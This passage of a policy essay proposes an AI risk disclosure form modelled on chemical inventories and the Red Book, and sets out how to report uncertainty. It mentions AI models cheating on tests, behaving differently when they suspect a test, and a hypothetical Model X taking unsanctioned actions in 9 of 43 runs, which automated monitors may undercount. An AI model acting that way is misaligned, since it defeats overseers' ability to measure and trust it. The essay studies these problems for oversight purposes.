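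There is also no agreed level at which a number should cause alarm. Stelling and colleagues found that all 12 companies scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would accept. Their thresholds often use words like "severe" without a measurable condition. Several companies judge risk relative to their competitors, which could let the whole industry lower its standards. A ranking of cheating rates might encourage this, because a company could be proud of 8% if its rivals were at 50%.

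Chemical regulation had similar critics. According to *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?*, Ralph Nader thought that risk assessment tried to be precise about things that cannot be measured precisely, and that endlessly refining it could become a reason to delay action on obvious harms.

Supporters of an inventory can reply that Congress did not wait for complete toxicity data in 1986. In 1984, the National Research Council estimated that no toxicity information was available for about 78% of the chemicals American industry made in large volumes. Even for well-studied substances, according to *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?*, federal agencies derived very different risk estimates from the same studies because they made different assumptions about low doses. DuPont's toxicologists linked PFAS to enlarged livers in rats in about 1961, but the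 company suppressed the evidence, and Congress did not add PFAS to the Toxics Release Inventory until 2019.

This is a good argument against waiting for perfect tests, but it proves less than it seems to. For AI, both the quantity and the effect of a hazard are in doubt, while in 1986 the missing data were mainly about toxicity. A plant could still weigh a chemical that nobody had studied, and if its effects were discovered later, researchers would know which of the old records mattered. The EPA had also chosen the extremely hazardous substances mainly for their acute toxicity, which animal tests had measured.

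A 1983 National Academy of Sciences report, known as the Red Book, helped agencies argue more clearly by dividing risk assessment into identifying the hazard, determining how harm depends on dose, estimating exposure, and describing the overall risk. AI researchers can identify some hazards with capability tests, and a list of a model's permissions gives a rough idea of exposure. But they know almost nothing about how harm depends on dose, since nobody can say how much more harm to expect from a model that scores 149 on a capability test than from one that scores 137.

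The Red Book also separated measuring a risk from deciding whether to accept it. An AI form should likewise report what the tests found without declaring the model safe. An inventory that does this seems worth having. Its most reliable entries would cover access, oversight and known incidents, and a legislature could require these now while researchers improve the tests.

### What the form should state about uncertainty

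Every rate should be reported with the number of runs behind it. Nine out of 43 is 21%, but if the runs are independent, the 95% confidence interval goes from about 11% to 35%. The number of runs matters even more when the result is zero. A developer that saw no misbehaviour in 300 runs could rule out only rates above about 1%. If its agents then did a million similar tasks, they could still cause up to about 10,000 incidents.

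The interval accounts only for chance variation, so the form should also list the model's version, instructions and tools, who ran the test, and whether the developer paid them. It should give separate rates for runs in which the model showed signs of suspecting a test and runs in which it did not. If the model showed such signs in 96% of runs, the remaining 4% might be too few to give a useful rate, and the form should include that caveat.

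Counts of misbehaviour should carry a warning that they are minimums. AISI uses an automated monitor to find cheating and checks the monitor against known examples. It treats the results as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. NIST says its figures show what its current tool detected "rather than an absolute claim about the behavior of any model", and a form could use nearly the same words.

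When a developer changes its measurement method, it should report the old and new figures side by side for a year. Otherwise, a narrower definition of cheating could make the model appear to have improved, much as changes in reporting distorted the Toxics Release Inventory.

An entry for Model X might read: "Unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs (21%; 95% interval 11% to 35%). An outside tester ran version 3 with internet access and without safeguards. An automated monitor found these cases and may have missed others. We have not measured how the model behaves when it does not suspect a test." If the developer had not run the test, it should have to write "not tested", because readers could easily mistake an empty box for a zero.
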